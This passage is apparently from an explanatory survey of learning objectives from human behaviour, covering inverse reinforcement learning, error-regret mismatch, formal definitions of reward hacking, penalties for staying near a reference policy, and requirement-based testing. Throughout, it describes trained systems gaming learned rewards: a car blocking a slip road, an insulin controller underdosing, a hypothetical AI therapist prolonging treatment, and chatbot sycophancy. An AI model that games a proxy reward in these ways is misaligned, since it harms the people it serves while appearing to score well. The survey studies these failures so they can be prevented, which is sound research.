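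The choice is harder when there are infinitely many candidate rewards. Rewards can be arbitrarily large, so the worst-case regret is infinite unless engineers cap them. Even with a cap, it is difficult to compute, and using it may make the car very timid. Averaging over the candidates requires weights, and Lazzati and Metelli show that the obvious choice, equal weight for every reward between −1 and 1, makes some policies more likely than others before any data arrive. They derive weights that avoid this bias.

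### The feasible reward set

Another response is to estimate all the candidates and postpone the choice. The feasible reward set contains every reward function under which the expert's policy is optimal. Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider tasks with a fixed number of steps and rewards between −1 and 1. A reward is in the set if and only if it has the form

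reward = (value now) − (expected value at the next step) − (penalty).

"Value" here can be any function of the situation and the step, so the first two terms are a potential. The penalty is zero for actions the expert takes and can be any non-negative number for the others, as long as the reward stays within its limits. From recordings of our driver, we can therefore infer that running a red light is no better than waiting, but not whether it is slightly worse or disastrous. The learned reward in the earlier stop-sign example had this fault at the blocked crossing.

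Even if the expert's policy is known, an algorithm has to learn how the world responds to actions. Metelli and colleagues let it choose any situation, action and step and observe what happens next, which counts as one sample. The goal is an estimated set that is within ε of the true one with probability at least 1 − δ. Every reward in either set must have a counterpart in the other that differs from it by at most ε everywhere. They prove that, for the hardest problems, any method that achieves this needs on average at least

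(1/1024) × (H³SA / ε²) × (½ ln(1/δ) + S/5) samples.

Here S is the number of situations, A the number of actions and H the number of steps. Each factor has a fairly simple origin:

- S and A come from hard cases in which one action slightly raises the chance of a good outcome. The algorithm has to test every action in every situation to find it.
- The 1/ε² is the same as for the bent coin, because telling a small advantage from none takes many trials.
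- Two of the three H's arise because an error in predicting the next situation can affect the reward over all the remaining steps. Predictions have to be H times as precise, which takes H² times as many samples.
- The third H applies only if the way the world responds can change from step to step, so that each step needs its own samples. If it cannot change, H² replaces H³ and 1/512 replaces 1/1024.
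- In the bracket, ln(1/δ) is the price of confidence. S/5 is the price of learning how likely each action is to lead to each of S possible next situations.

A toy driving problem with ten positions, ten speeds and ten gaps to the car in front has 1,000 situations. With ten actions, 20 steps, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, the bound is about 1.6 billion samples, or 158 million if the world's response never changes. Doubling the number of situations roughly quadruples the samples required, because S appears twice in the bound.

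Metelli and colleagues also prove an upper bound for a simple method that samples every combination of situation, action and step equally often until its margins of error are small enough. The number of samples it needs grows at the same rate as the lower bound, apart from logarithmic factors, so no method can improve on that rate by more than those factors on the hardest problems. The two bounds match only in their growth. Their leading constants, 8 and 1/1024, differ by a factor of more than 8,000, so a developer could not use them to estimate how many samples a project needs. Easier problems may need far fewer samples, but how many is still an open question.

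Assuming a simpler reward to save data, such as one that depends on the situation and not on the action, can make the inferred reward more sensitive to estimation errors. Suppose an expert chooses an action that leads to outcome X 51 percent of the time and outcome Y otherwise, over another action that gives even odds. Under the simpler assumption, X must be at least as good as Y. If the algorithm estimates the 51 percent chance as 49 percent, it concludes that Y is at least as good as X. An even smaller error could reverse the conclusion if the true chance were closer to 50 percent.

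A perfect estimate of the set would still contain both the crash reward and the fine reward.

### Large problems and reward compatibility

A real car faces far more than 1,000 situations. In ordinary reinforcement learning, theorists often handle this by assuming that rewards and the world's responses are weighted sums of a modest number, d, of known features. *Reward Compatibility* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2025) proves that, even under this assumption, any method that reliably estimates the feasible set may need at least one observation of the expert in every situation.

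The proof uses a task with one step and two actions. The first action earns θ in every situation, the second earns 0, and θ is between −1 and 1. If the expert always takes the first action, θ can be anything from 0 to 1. If the expert takes the second action in even one situation out of a billion and the first in all the others, θ must be exactly 0, since any other value would make one of the expert's choices a mistake. An algorithm with no record from that one situation cannot distinguish the two cases.

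The trouble comes from treating every imperfect explanation as equally bad. Lazzati and colleagues replace the yes-or-no test with a measure of how much the expert would be giving up:

incompatibility of a reward = best possible return under it − expert's return under it.

The feasible set consists of the rewards with an incompatibility of 0. In their example, an expert who could have a muffin, a cake or a soup eats the muffin. A reward of 0.99 for the muffin, 1 for the cake and 0 for the soup has an incompatibility of 0.01. Lowering the muffin's reward to 0 raises the incompatibility to 1. Neither reward is in the feasible set, but the first explains the expert's choice better. In the task with a single exception, even θ = 1 has an incompatibility of only 1/S, so missing the exception hardly matters.

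The algorithm now only has to accept or reject a proposed reward, which is easier. It explores the environment to estimate the best possible return, subtracts the average reward over the expert's records, and accepts the reward if the difference is below a threshold. With d features, the exploration needs roughly H⁵d(d + ln(1/δ))/ε² samples, which no longer depends on S.

However, the algorithm also accepts more rewards, some of which are dangerous to train on. A reward of 0.99 for the muffin, 0 for the cake and 1 for the soup also has an incompatibility of 0.01. A system trained on this reward will serve soup every time, even if the expert hates it. This can happen because compatibility measures how well the expert does under the proposed reward, while the diner cares about regret, which measures how well the system does under the expert's reward.

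A car that might hurt somebody also can't learn by exploring. Lazzati and colleagues give a version that uses only existing records, for problems small enough to list every situation. The number of records it needs is proportional to 1/d_min, where d_min, a measure of data coverage, is the probability of the rarest combination of situation and action that occurs in the expert's or the recorded driving. If that combination turns up once in a million steps, the number of records needed includes a factor of a million.

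### What imperfect experts add

Human drivers are not optimal, but this can make their objective easier to infer. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (Poiani, Curti and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a racing team that employs both professionals and weaker drivers, and knows roughly how much weaker they are. Suppose the best driver always takes action A in some situation and a weaker driver, who is at most ξ worse overall, always takes action B. Then B cannot be much more than ξ worse than A. This limits how large the penalty for choosing B can be, which the best driver's behaviour alone leaves open. The method helps only if the weaker driver acts differently and still does nearly as well, and it requires extra data, especially if the weaker drivers behave erratically.

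Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, infer rewards without assuming that any demonstrator is optimal. The developer sets an upper bound on how far each demonstrator falls short of optimal, and the algorithm keeps only the rewards consistent with every bound, so adding demonstrators can only shrink the set. Kim and colleagues prove that the set can shrink to the correct reward even if no demonstrator is close to optimal, as long as the demonstrators' mistakes are varied enough to rule out each wrong reward. They also construct cases in which two standard methods, one based on maximum entropy and one on ranking the demonstrators, keep a fixed error while their own method's error becomes arbitrarily small. A constant reward is consistent with any bounds, so an extra rule is needed to exclude it.

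If a developer declares that a driver is within 1 percent of the best possible performance when the real gap is 5 percent, the algorithm may discard the true reward. In racing, a developer can measure the gap from lap times, but for considerate driving it is hard to see how anyone could know it without already knowing the objective.

### Wrong assumptions about how people choose

All of these methods need a model of how people turn goals into actions. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain that most algorithms assume people choose the best action, perhaps with some random mistakes. Real people depart from this systematically. For example, someone might take £100 today over £110 tomorrow, but prefer £110 in 31 days to £100 in 30 days. Standard models discount each day's delay by the same factor, so they cannot explain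 both choices, and the algorithm will either treat one as a mistake or distort the reward to fit. Most models also assume people are indifferent to risk, which matters especially when inferring what investors want.

A model can also be wrong about which options a person had. A driver might stay behind a slow lorry because a hill hides the oncoming traffic. If the algorithm's model wrongly treats overtaking as safe, the algorithm will infer that she likes driving slowly, and more data would make it more confident in that inference. Skalse and Abate cite work showing that mistakes of this kind are sometimes catastrophic. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* describes the general problem, in which a learned reward absorbs the beliefs and constraints that the model leaves out.

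Skalse and Abate report that Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) proved that learning people's biases and goals together from the same records always allows degenerate solutions, even if the algorithm prefers simple explanations. For example, a driver who stops at red lights might want to stop and be good at getting what she wants, or she might want to run them and reliably fail. Her driving fits both explanations, so the reason for preferring the first has to come from something other than the records.

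Learning a reward from human behaviour can still be useful. Chan and colleagues (2021) found in experiments that a better model of human choice reduces the error in the learned reward. Skalse and Abate doubt that any model will be free of error outside very narrow settings, so they work out which departures from the standard models lead to wrong conclusions about the reward.

### Treating means as ends

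Preference learning can miss the reason for a choice. Marklund and colleagues give the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may like the taste of vegetables, or she may dislike it and eat them for her health. An assistant should cook more vegetables in the first case and look for healthier ice cream in the second.

The choice formula above assumes that people judge a clip only by the rewards in it. Marklund and colleagues suppose that people also consider where the clip ends and the rewards they expect to follow, called the value of the final situation. They prove that if people compare single moves in this way but the algorithm assumes they do not, the learned reward is the value function plus a constant, even with unlimited data. It therefore measures a situation's expected future reward rather than its immediate reward.

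Their main example, which has three states, shows how much damage this can do. In the common state the reward is 0, and an agent that tries to move on succeeds with a small probability at each step, say 1 in 100. It then reaches an intermediate state, which has a reward of −1 but leads straight to the goal if the agent moves on. The goal gives a reward of 20 and sends the agent back to the common state. The agent can also choose to stay in the common or the intermediate state.

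Under the true reward, the best policy is to keep moving. A full round takes 102 steps on average and earns 20 − 1 = 19, or about 0.19 per step. The worst policy is to stay in the intermediate state, which earns −1 per step. The values, however, look like this:

| State | True reward | Value (relative to the common state) |
|---|---|---|
| Common | 0 | 0 |
| Intermediate | −1 | 18.6 |
| Goal | 20 | 19.8 |

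The intermediate state is almost as valuable as the goal because the goal is one step away. An agent that treats value as reward gets 18.6 per step by staying in the intermediate state and only about 0.38 by going round, so it stays, and people get the worst possible outcome.

An agent can get stuck even when its learned reward only partly confuses value with reward. If the learned reward is 93 percent true reward and 7 percent value, staying in the intermediate state yields about 0.37 per step and going round yields about 0.20, so the agent stays. At 5 percent value, it keeps moving. Marklund and colleagues prove that no share of value above zero is safe in general, because for any fixed share the agent gets stuck in the intermediate state if the goal's reward is large enough and the goal takes long enough to reach again.

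A learned reward that contains value gives the agent that value again at every step. Value resembles a potential, but adding a potential to the reward is harmless because the agent loses on leaving a high-potential state what it gained on arriving, so it earns nothing extra by staying there.

Marklund and colleagues cite an experiment by Ibarz and colleagues (2018), who trained an agent on learned rewards to play the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The player has to use a ladder to reach a key, but the agent stayed on the top rung indefinitely. Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for obsessive compulsive disorder, trained on professionals' preferences between transcripts. The therapist earns reward for persuading a patient to resist a compulsion for one minute, because that is a step towards a cure. Once cured, the patient leaves and the therapist earns nothing more, so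 it might keep asking for one minute forever. The theorem covers only the three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues think real learned rewards are unlikely to be an exact mixture of reward and value. They still expect the same problem wherever the goal is hard to revisit and a promising but unrewarding state is easy to stay in.

### When copying is enough

A system can learn from people without knowing their reasons if it will work in the same conditions as they do and their behaviour is good enough. In the red-light driver's home city, a car that avoids fines is as safe as one that avoids crashes. Skalse and Abate likewise note that, for imitation, an inferred reward can be wrong about people's intentions as long as it helps to reproduce their behaviour. Engineers can also skip the reward and copy the actions directly, but the resulting system is at risk when it drifts into situations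 the people never faced, as Waymo's network did when researchers nudged it off its path.

The reasons behind a person's behaviour matter when conditions change. A person in a small car might follow the vehicle ahead at 30 metres. A loaded lorry takes longer to stop, so copying that distance would be dangerous. If the lorry shared the driver's aim of being able to stop in time, it would keep a longer gap. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) similarly asks whether a reward learned from one car in one city could train another car in another city.

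The best way so far to reduce ambiguity about people's objectives is to observe them in more than one environment. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut et al., 2026) builds on proofs that two sufficiently different environments can remove the ambiguity that one leaves. Its algorithm first collects demonstrations in each available environment in turn until its estimate is reliable, then collects each new demonstration where it is expected to be most informative. The worst regret across those environments falls roughly in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of rounds of demonstrations. In experiments, the algorithm needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than other methods to learn a reward that transferred equally well.

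The guarantee assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the expert's choices are random to a known degree. If the expert departs from this model, the regret bound grows in proportion to the expert's shortfall. Some error may remain in environments unlike any available, however many demonstrations people give. For the red-light driver, a few hours of recordings from a town without cameras would be more useful than another year of recordings from home.

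The inferred objective does not always have to be exact. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes a proof that a reward can transfer to new environments without being fully identified, if the environments in the data differ enough. Ambiguity about a driver's motives does no harm if every reward consistent with the data leads to the same actions wherever the car will go.

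## When a nearly correct objective produces harmful behaviour

Engineers measure the error of a learned reward on records of human driving. A policy trained on that reward drives differently from the humans, so it reaches situations that the records barely contain, where the reward may be badly wrong. In a post on the forum LessWrong summarising their paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, Lukas Fluri and colleagues (2025) call this an error-regret mismatch, in which the learned reward has a low average error on its training data but the best policy under it has a high regret.

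### How training finds a rare error

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example with a model that answers a question in one of three ways. The learned reward is 60 percent true value and 40 percent an irrelevant feature, such as a confident tone.

| Reply | How often the model gives it | True value | Irrelevant feature | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
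| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

On the model's ordinary replies, the learned reward correctly ranks reply A above reply B, and its correlation with the true value is 0.88. A and B together make up 98 percent of these replies. But a model trained to maximise the learned reward gives reply C every time, which lowers the average true value from 0.74 to 0.4.

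The error on C affected one reply in 50 before training and affects all of them afterwards. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) calls this amplification, and the size of the amplification depends on data coverage, as in the earlier bound on regret. RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the common method of training chatbots on a reward fitted to people's preferences. Ordinary prediction avoids this problem as long as training and test cases come from the same source. Errors in a weather forecast don't change the weather, whereas a policy's choices determine which cases it meets next.

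### Which training data are safe

Fluri and colleagues ask what training data would rule out a mismatch. They describe the data by how often each combination of situation and action occurs, and set two limits. The first, ε, is the largest average error allowed in the learned reward, as a fraction of the gap between the highest and lowest true rewards. The second, L, limits regret, which is measured from 0 to 1. The data are safe if every learned reward with an average error of at most ε leads to a policy with regret below L. A single learned reward that meets the error limit but leads to a policy with regret of L or more makes the data unsafe, however unlikely training is to produce it.

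By the first theorem, if every combination occurs in the data with probability above zero, the data is safe for a small enough ε. As the average error shrinks towards zero, so must the error on each combination, and eventually the learned reward and the true reward have the same best policies.

How small ε must be is another matter. Fluri and colleagues prove that the data are safe if

ε < (1/√2) × k × d_min × L.

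As before, d_min is the probability of the rarest combination in the data. The factor k is the gap between the best and worst policies' returns divided by the largest gap that rewards of this size could produce, so it is at most 1.

Suppose there are a million combinations, the data cover them evenly, and the regret limit is 0.1. Then d_min is one in a million, and ε can be at most 0.707 × 0.000001 × 0.1, or about 7 in 100 million. Fluri and colleagues also show that the bound is tight up to a factor of √2, so a better proof could raise the limit on ε to at most about 1 in 10 million.

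The limit is so strict because a reward with a small average error can still have a large error in one place. Suppose there are a million evenly covered combinations, and the reward is exactly right at all but one, where it is too high by 7 percent of the full range. The average error is then 7 in 100 million. A policy that spent all its time at that combination would look 0.07 better than it is, which is within the regret limit. If the average error were one in a million, the reward at that combination could be too high by the full range, and the worst policy might look like the best.

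A real car would also face more than a million combinations, and its records would cover them very unevenly. If the rarest combination turns up once in a billion steps, the limit falls to 7 in 100 billion. Even the limit for evenly spread records would be hard to check. If the reward's mistakes were rare but as large as possible, checking that limit with 95 percent confidence would take about 42 million labelled examples without one mistake, using the rule of dividing 3 by the failure rate. Hospital records have the same difficulty with treatments that doctors rarely give.

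### Bad policies in places the data barely cover

Developers usually choose a tolerable error ε, then train until they reach it. Fluri and colleagues prove that, for any fixed ε, the data are unsafe if some policy has regret of at least L and the state-action pairs it visits make up less than a fraction ε of the data.

The proof constructs a learned reward that is correct everywhere except on the combinations that the bad policy visits, where it gives the highest possible reward. Those combinations are rare enough in the data that the average error stays below ε. The bad policy earns the highest reward at every step, so it is optimal under the learned reward.

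Human drivers spend much less than 1 percent of their time on the wrong side of the road, so a reward that is wrong about every such situation can still have an average error below 1 percent when measured on human driving. A car trained on that reward could pull out of its parking space, cross the centre line and stay on the wrong side.

More data of the same kind does not help, because the proof depends only on the proportions. Developers could deliberately collect more examples of wrong-side driving, but there may be too many ways to drive badly. Fluri and colleagues prove that no mix of data is safe if there are at least 1/ε policies that each have regret of at least L and no two of them ever visit the same combination. If ε is 0.01, a hundred such policies are enough, because the combinations visited by at least one of them must make up no more than 1 percent of the data, and the construction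 works for that policy.

This condition fits chatbots better than cars. A chatbot can give the same harmful answer in many languages and codes, and each version counts as a separate bad policy. Fluri and colleagues imagine a harmful reply in which a cat emoji replaces every space. The training data would contain hardly any such replies, so giving them a high reward would barely change the average error. Policies that start from the same situation overlap unless their first actions differ. A car controller with ten possible actions therefore allows at most ten non-overlapping policies, and the theorem does not apply when ε is below 0.1.

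Many developers use regularisation, which adds a penalty for departing from a reference policy they already trust, such as a model of ordinary human driving. Fluri and colleagues prove that this has the same strengths and weaknesses as training without the penalty. If the data cover every combination and the reward's error is small enough, the trained policy has lower regret than the reference policy, as long as the reference could be improved on despite the penalty. But whatever fixed strength the developers choose for the penalty, the data are unsafe if the worst policy's combinations are rare enough, because a learned reward can then be high enough there to outweigh the penalty. Rare enough means at most ε/(1 + C) of the data, where C depends on the task and the penalty. If C were 9, the limit would be ε/10.

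Another theorem covers RLHF with preference data and the usual penalty. The data are unsafe if every prompt has some bad reply that the reference model is sufficiently unlikely to give. Fluri and colleagues expect this condition to hold for real language models, which assign most of their probability to a tiny fraction of the possible replies.

For training without a penalty, they also find a list of linear inequalities that tests exactly whether data are safe. The test requires knowing the true reward, so it is usable only in toy problems.

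### Worst cases and typical cases

The proofs show that a harmful learned reward could pass the error test, but they do not give the probability that a neural network would learn it. Fluri and colleagues acknowledge this. They treat training as a black box, note that deep learning often does better than worst-case theory predicts, and call their results weak evidence that current methods are not ready for high-stakes use. They suggest that the mismatch may explain why chatbots remain vulnerable to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safety training, but they have not shown that it does.

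Experiments give the objection some support. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a large reward model in place of human judges, so they could measure the true reward. They fitted smaller reward models to between 600 and 300,000 of its comparisons. For each of 128 new prompts, they then chose the reply with the highest learned reward from up to 8,192 candidates. The true reward of the chosen replies rose well above the original model's average, and the largest gain grew roughly as the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons.

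Their theory limits the gain to an amount proportional to √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the trained model's replies differ from the original model's. Taking the best of 8,192 replies corresponds to a K of about 8. Developers should therefore let K grow only as fast as log M, because further optimisation cannot increase the gain and may reduce it. The benefit of extra data shrinks quickly. A 500-fold increase, from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, raises √(log M) by only 40 percent.

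Optimising a typical learned reward by the right amount seems to make a model better on average. This is less reassuring for a car or a hospital, because an average over 128 prompts would hardly reflect a disaster that happens once in a million cases. Aouad and colleagues also found the best stopping point by using the true reward, which developers normally cannot see.

Training often continues past the point where raising the learned score improves actual quality. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that, across training methods and model sizes, the learned score keeps rising while actual quality levels off and then declines. Refitting the reward to new human feedback slows the decline, but each round helps less.

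Typical learners may also be safe partly because they are weak. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove that under certain conditions a sufficiently capable system pursuing a fixed, slightly wrong objective tends to cause a catastrophe, even though simple or random behaviour would be safe. Under those conditions, limiting the system's capability by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and still produces valuable results. If they are right, the record of today's systems is a poor guide to how a stronger optimiser would behave with the same reward.

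### Defining reward hacking

Proving that a method prevents reward hacking requires an exact definition of reward hacking. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe et al., 2022) gives the first formal definition. A proxy reward is unhackable if increasing the return under it can never decrease the true return.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the owner rewards it only for the attic and the bedroom, this stand-in reward is unhackable, because no plan that scores higher is worse for the owner. If the owner rewards it only for the attic, the robot will prefer cleaning the attic to cleaning both other rooms, which is worse for the owner. Ignoring small differences in value can also lead the robot to a worse plan. Suppose the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 3, and the owner gives the same reward for each. The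 robot then prefers cleaning the attic and bedroom, worth 2.5 together, to cleaning only the kitchen, worth 3.

Skalse and colleagues prove that almost no stand-in is unhackable once policies can involve chance. The exceptions are a constant reward and a reward that ranks all policies exactly as the true one does. To see why, represent each policy as a point whose coordinates are how often it takes each action in each situation. Each reward has a direction in which it rises fastest. If the true reward rises towards the north and the stand-in towards the north-east, a step just south of east raises the stand-in and lowers the true reward. Policies that involve chance fill a solid region, so there is always room for such a step somewhere in it.

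This definition is so strict that it counts a stand-in reward as hackable even if the harmful step is tiny and the resulting policy is still far better than current practice. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that the definition is conservative and leave open whether a hackable reward could be safe under limited optimisation.

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) replaced the 2022 definition of reward hacking with one based on a reference policy. A stand-in is acceptable if its correlation r with the true reward is positive over the situations and actions that the reference policy visits. Reward hacking occurs if a policy trained on the stand-in has a lower true return than the reference policy. The three-reply example meets this definition, because the correlation is 0.88 and training lowers the true value from 0.74 to 0.4. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback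 to Mitigate Reward Hacking* adopts the same definition and notes that it is less strict than the 2022 one.

Learned rewards meet the correlation condition if they fit their training data well. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that if the mean squared error on the reference policy's behaviour is at most a fraction ε of the true reward's variance, the correlation is at least 1 − ε. The definition thus covers the case that Fluri and colleagues worry about, in which a reward is accurate on its data but fails when a policy is trained on it.

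### Staying close to a trusted policy

If the correlation holds where the reference policy goes, a natural remedy is to train on the learned reward but penalise going elsewhere. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [learned gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)].

Both gains are measured relative to the reference policy, in units of each reward's standard deviation under that policy. The χ² (chi-squared) divergence measures how differently the new policy behaves from the reference policy. For each thing the new policy does, we divide its probability under the new policy by its probability under the reference policy. The χ² divergence is the average of these ratios over the new policy's behaviour, minus 1. A model that always gives reply C does so 50 times as often as the reference policy, so its χ² is 49.

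The proof splits the learned reward into a part that follows the true reward and a leftover. The leftover has variance 1 − r², and a standard inequality limits how much it can mislead anyone to the square root of this variance times χ². For the three replies, the bound gives:

| Policy | Learned gain | χ² | Guaranteed true gain | Actual true gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always reply A | 0.97 | 1.04 | 0.55 | 1.00 |
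| Always reply C | 1.25 | 49 | −2.39 | −2.19 |

Reply C has a higher learned reward than reply A, but a developer who maximises the guaranteed gain will choose A. The reference policy has a guaranteed gain of zero, so the policy with the largest guaranteed gain is never worse than the reference.

This is consistent with the theorem that a penalty of fixed strength can fail, because Laidlaw and colleagues set the strength according to the correlation between the learned and true rewards. A huge error in a rare situation lowers that correlation, so the penalty must be stronger. But developers cannot observe the correlation, because they cannot observe the true reward. If they overestimate it, the penalty is too weak and the guarantee fails.

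The guarantee also gives little information about how good the policy will be. For any correlation between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct problems in which a better policy exists but the bound never rises above zero. The bound also excludes anything the reference policy never does, so the car cannot learn a useful manoeuvre under this guarantee if no human driver in the records performed it. The trained policy is provably close to the best possible only if the reference policy was already close or the guaranteed gain is large enough to make up the difference.

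### Traffic and insulin

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalty in simulators whose true reward they knew. In one, a few computer-controlled cars join human drivers merging onto a motorway. The true reward is a short average journey time, and the stand-in is the average speed of all cars. The reference policy copies a standard model of human driving. Without the penalty, a computer-controlled car stops on the slip road and blocks everyone behind it. Traffic on the motorway then flows freely, which raises the average speed, but the cars on the slip road never arrive.

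In the other simulator, a program doses insulin for patients with type 1 diabetes. The true reward is a standard measure of health risk, while the stand-in reward prioritizes saving money on insulin. The reference policy copies a conventional feedback controller.

The table gives the true returns in thousands, and numbers closer to zero are better. Each is the median of five runs at the best penalty strength that Laidlaw and colleagues tried.

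| Training | Traffic | Insulin |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-in reward, no penalty | −57.4 | −599.0 |
| None (reference policy) | −2.28 | −72.6 |
| Stand-in, penalty on changed actions (KL) | −1.33 | −73.4 |
| Stand-in, penalty on changed situations and actions (χ²) | −1.15 | −47.6 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −43.4 |

In both cases, the penalty on situations and actions closed about 85 percent of the gap between the reference policy and training on the true reward. The usual penalty, which compares only the two policies' actions in each situation, worked nearly as well for traffic but did not help with insulin. If a program gives slightly less insulin than the reference at every step, its actions differ little from the reference's, but the patient's glucose can move far outside the healthy range over time. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost no penalty based on actions alone can guarantee an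 improvement. For a chatbot that gives a single reply, the two kinds of penalty are the same, because the reply does not lead to a new situation.

These results are encouraging, but the conditions were favourable. The reference policies were already decent, and the stand-in rewards in both simulators were hand-written. In a chatbot experiment with a learned reward, the gain was smaller. The reference model scored 16.4, compared with 9.2 after training without a penalty and 16.9 with the best penalty. In a simulated pandemic, the best penalty closed only about a fifth of the gap. Developers without access to the true reward would also need another way to choose the penalty strength.

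Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) consider the guarantee weak. In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, they calculate the worst true reward the correlation allows. For the policy that always gives reply A, this raises the guaranteed gain from 0.55 to 0.70. Their method had better worst-case returns than Laidlaw and colleagues' method across five simulated environments, but it still assumes that developers know the correlation.

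### Labelling what training will find

Another remedy is to correct the learned reward for the behaviour that training will steer the policy towards. *How to post-train on a surrogate* studies this for language models trained on the scores of an automated judge. Suppose a model can give 100 different bad replies that the judge overrates, and these together make up 0.1 percent of its output. Experts label a random sample of the model's replies and correct the judge wherever a label shows a mistake. If they label fewer than about 71,000 replies, there is at least a 95 percent chance that the sample misses enough bad replies for strong training to raise their share of the output to at least 11 percent. In that case, still stronger training pushes the share towards 100 percent.

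The alternative is to sample replies that the model might give after training, including ones it rarely gives now. In the same example, about 1,500 labels are enough to find and correct all 100 bad replies with the same probability. In experiments on writing clinical notes and on sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), correcting the judge this way reduced reward hacking, but correcting it on ordinary samples did not. Like the regret bound from the same work, the method relies on an assumption about the true reward that developers typically cannot verify. Here the assumption is that the true reward is close to the judge's scores.

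## Testing a system against requirements it was not trained on

Even after correction, a learned reward is a single score meant to represent everything people want. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua suggest writing many small requirements instead, training a system on some of them and testing it on the rest. If it meets those too, it has probably learned something that the requirements have in common. Their framework, Aligned-PAC, extends PAC learning from unseen examples to unseen requirements.

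### Many requirements in place of one score

A requirement consists of a loss, a set of situations and a limit on the average loss. The loss is a number from 0 to 1 that measures how badly the system did on an example from those situations. For a car, one requirement might limit how far it strays from human paths in ordinary driving, and another might limit how often it hits an obstacle in a collection of hazardous situations.

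Suppose hazards make up one in 1,000 recorded situations. Car A has a loss of 0.10 in ordinary driving but hits half of the hazards. Car B has a loss of 0.11 in ordinary driving and hits 0.5 percent of the hazards. Over all the records, A's average loss is 0.1004 and B's is 0.1099, so a developer who compares averages will choose A. If the loss must instead stay below 0.15 in ordinary driving and 0.01 on hazards, B meets both requirements and A fails the second. A imitates ordinary driving slightly better, but this gives it no advantage because both cars are within that limit.

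Aligned-PAC imagines a large pool of possible requirements, each with some probability of coming up. The aim is to find the policy with the smallest value of

P(average loss on a randomly drawn requirement > its limit).

A learner gets n requirements from the pool and can draw examples for each, up to m in total. It may draw more examples for requirements that look doubtful. Extra examples improve its knowledge of those n requirements, but only extra requirements help it learn about the rest of the pool.

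Because the objective counts broken requirements, a policy can still improve its score by breaking one requirement about pedestrians to meet two about comfort. Developers can prevent this by giving the pedestrian requirement a higher probability, but then someone has to decide how many comfort requirements it is worth.

### The misalignment gap

The misalignment gap measures how much worse a trained system does on the whole pool of requirements than on the ones it was trained on. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua score each requirement by the square of the amount by which the system exceeds the limit, or zero if it is within the limit. The gap is the average score over the pool minus the average over the training requirements. A system that violates every requirement by the same amount has a gap of zero, so a small gap is reassuring only if the average training score is also small.

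The simplest way to estimate the gap is to draw N new requirements, test the system on k fresh examples of each, do the same for N draws from the training requirements, and subtract. They prove that the estimate is within ε of the true gap, with probability at least 1 − δ, if

N = 8 ln(4/δ) / ε² and k = 1/ε, both rounded up.

An accuracy of 0.1 at 95 percent confidence requires 3,506 new requirements and 70,120 examples. That accuracy is poor, since a system that exceeds every limit by 0.3 scores only 0.09. An accuracy of 0.01 takes about 350,000 new requirements and 70 million examples.

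Noise in small samples inflates the score. If a system's true loss is exactly at a limit of 0.5, its true score is zero, but its loss on a small sample will often be above 0.5 by chance. The score squares any excess over the limit and counts results below it as zero, so the errors don't cancel. With a pass-or-fail loss and k examples, the false score is 1/(8k) on average, or 0.0125 for ten examples. Testing more requirements does not remove this error.

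A more elaborate method tests most requirements on very few examples and a few requirements in depth, then uses the deeper tests to correct the bias in the shallow ones. The number of examples then grows with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε³. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua prove that no method can beat this rate in the worst case. The number of new requirements must also grow with 1/ε², even if the exact loss on each one is known. However, with the sample sizes used in the proof, the elaborate method needs about 440 million examples for an accuracy of 0.01, six times as many as the simple method. It needs fewer examples than the simple method only when ε is below about 0.0015.

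These theorems assume nothing about the system, so they apply to a neural network of any size. They do assume that developers finish the system before drawing the test requirements and draw them independently from the pool that matters.

### Passing every test

Often a developer only needs to know that the system breaks few requirements badly. For this, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua offer a simpler test, which accepts a system only if its average loss is within the limit on every requirement drawn. Suppose the developer wants to reject, with probability at least 95 percent, any system that exceeds the limit by more than 0.1 on more than 1 percent of the pool. The margin is γ = 0.1, the share is ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05. The theorem gives

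examples per requirement = ln 2 / (2γ²) = 34.7, rounded up to 35,

requirements = 2 ln(1/δ) / ε = 599.1, rounded up to 600.

The test therefore takes 21,000 examples, 35 for each of the 600 requirements drawn. With 35 examples, it has at least an even chance of detecting a violation of more than 0.1. If the system breaks more than 1 percent of requirements by that much, each draw has at least a 0.5 percent chance of revealing a violation. The chance that all 600 draws miss is at most 0.995 to the power of 600, or just under 5 percent. The test takes far fewer examples than estimating the gap because it doesn't need an accurate loss for any single requirement.

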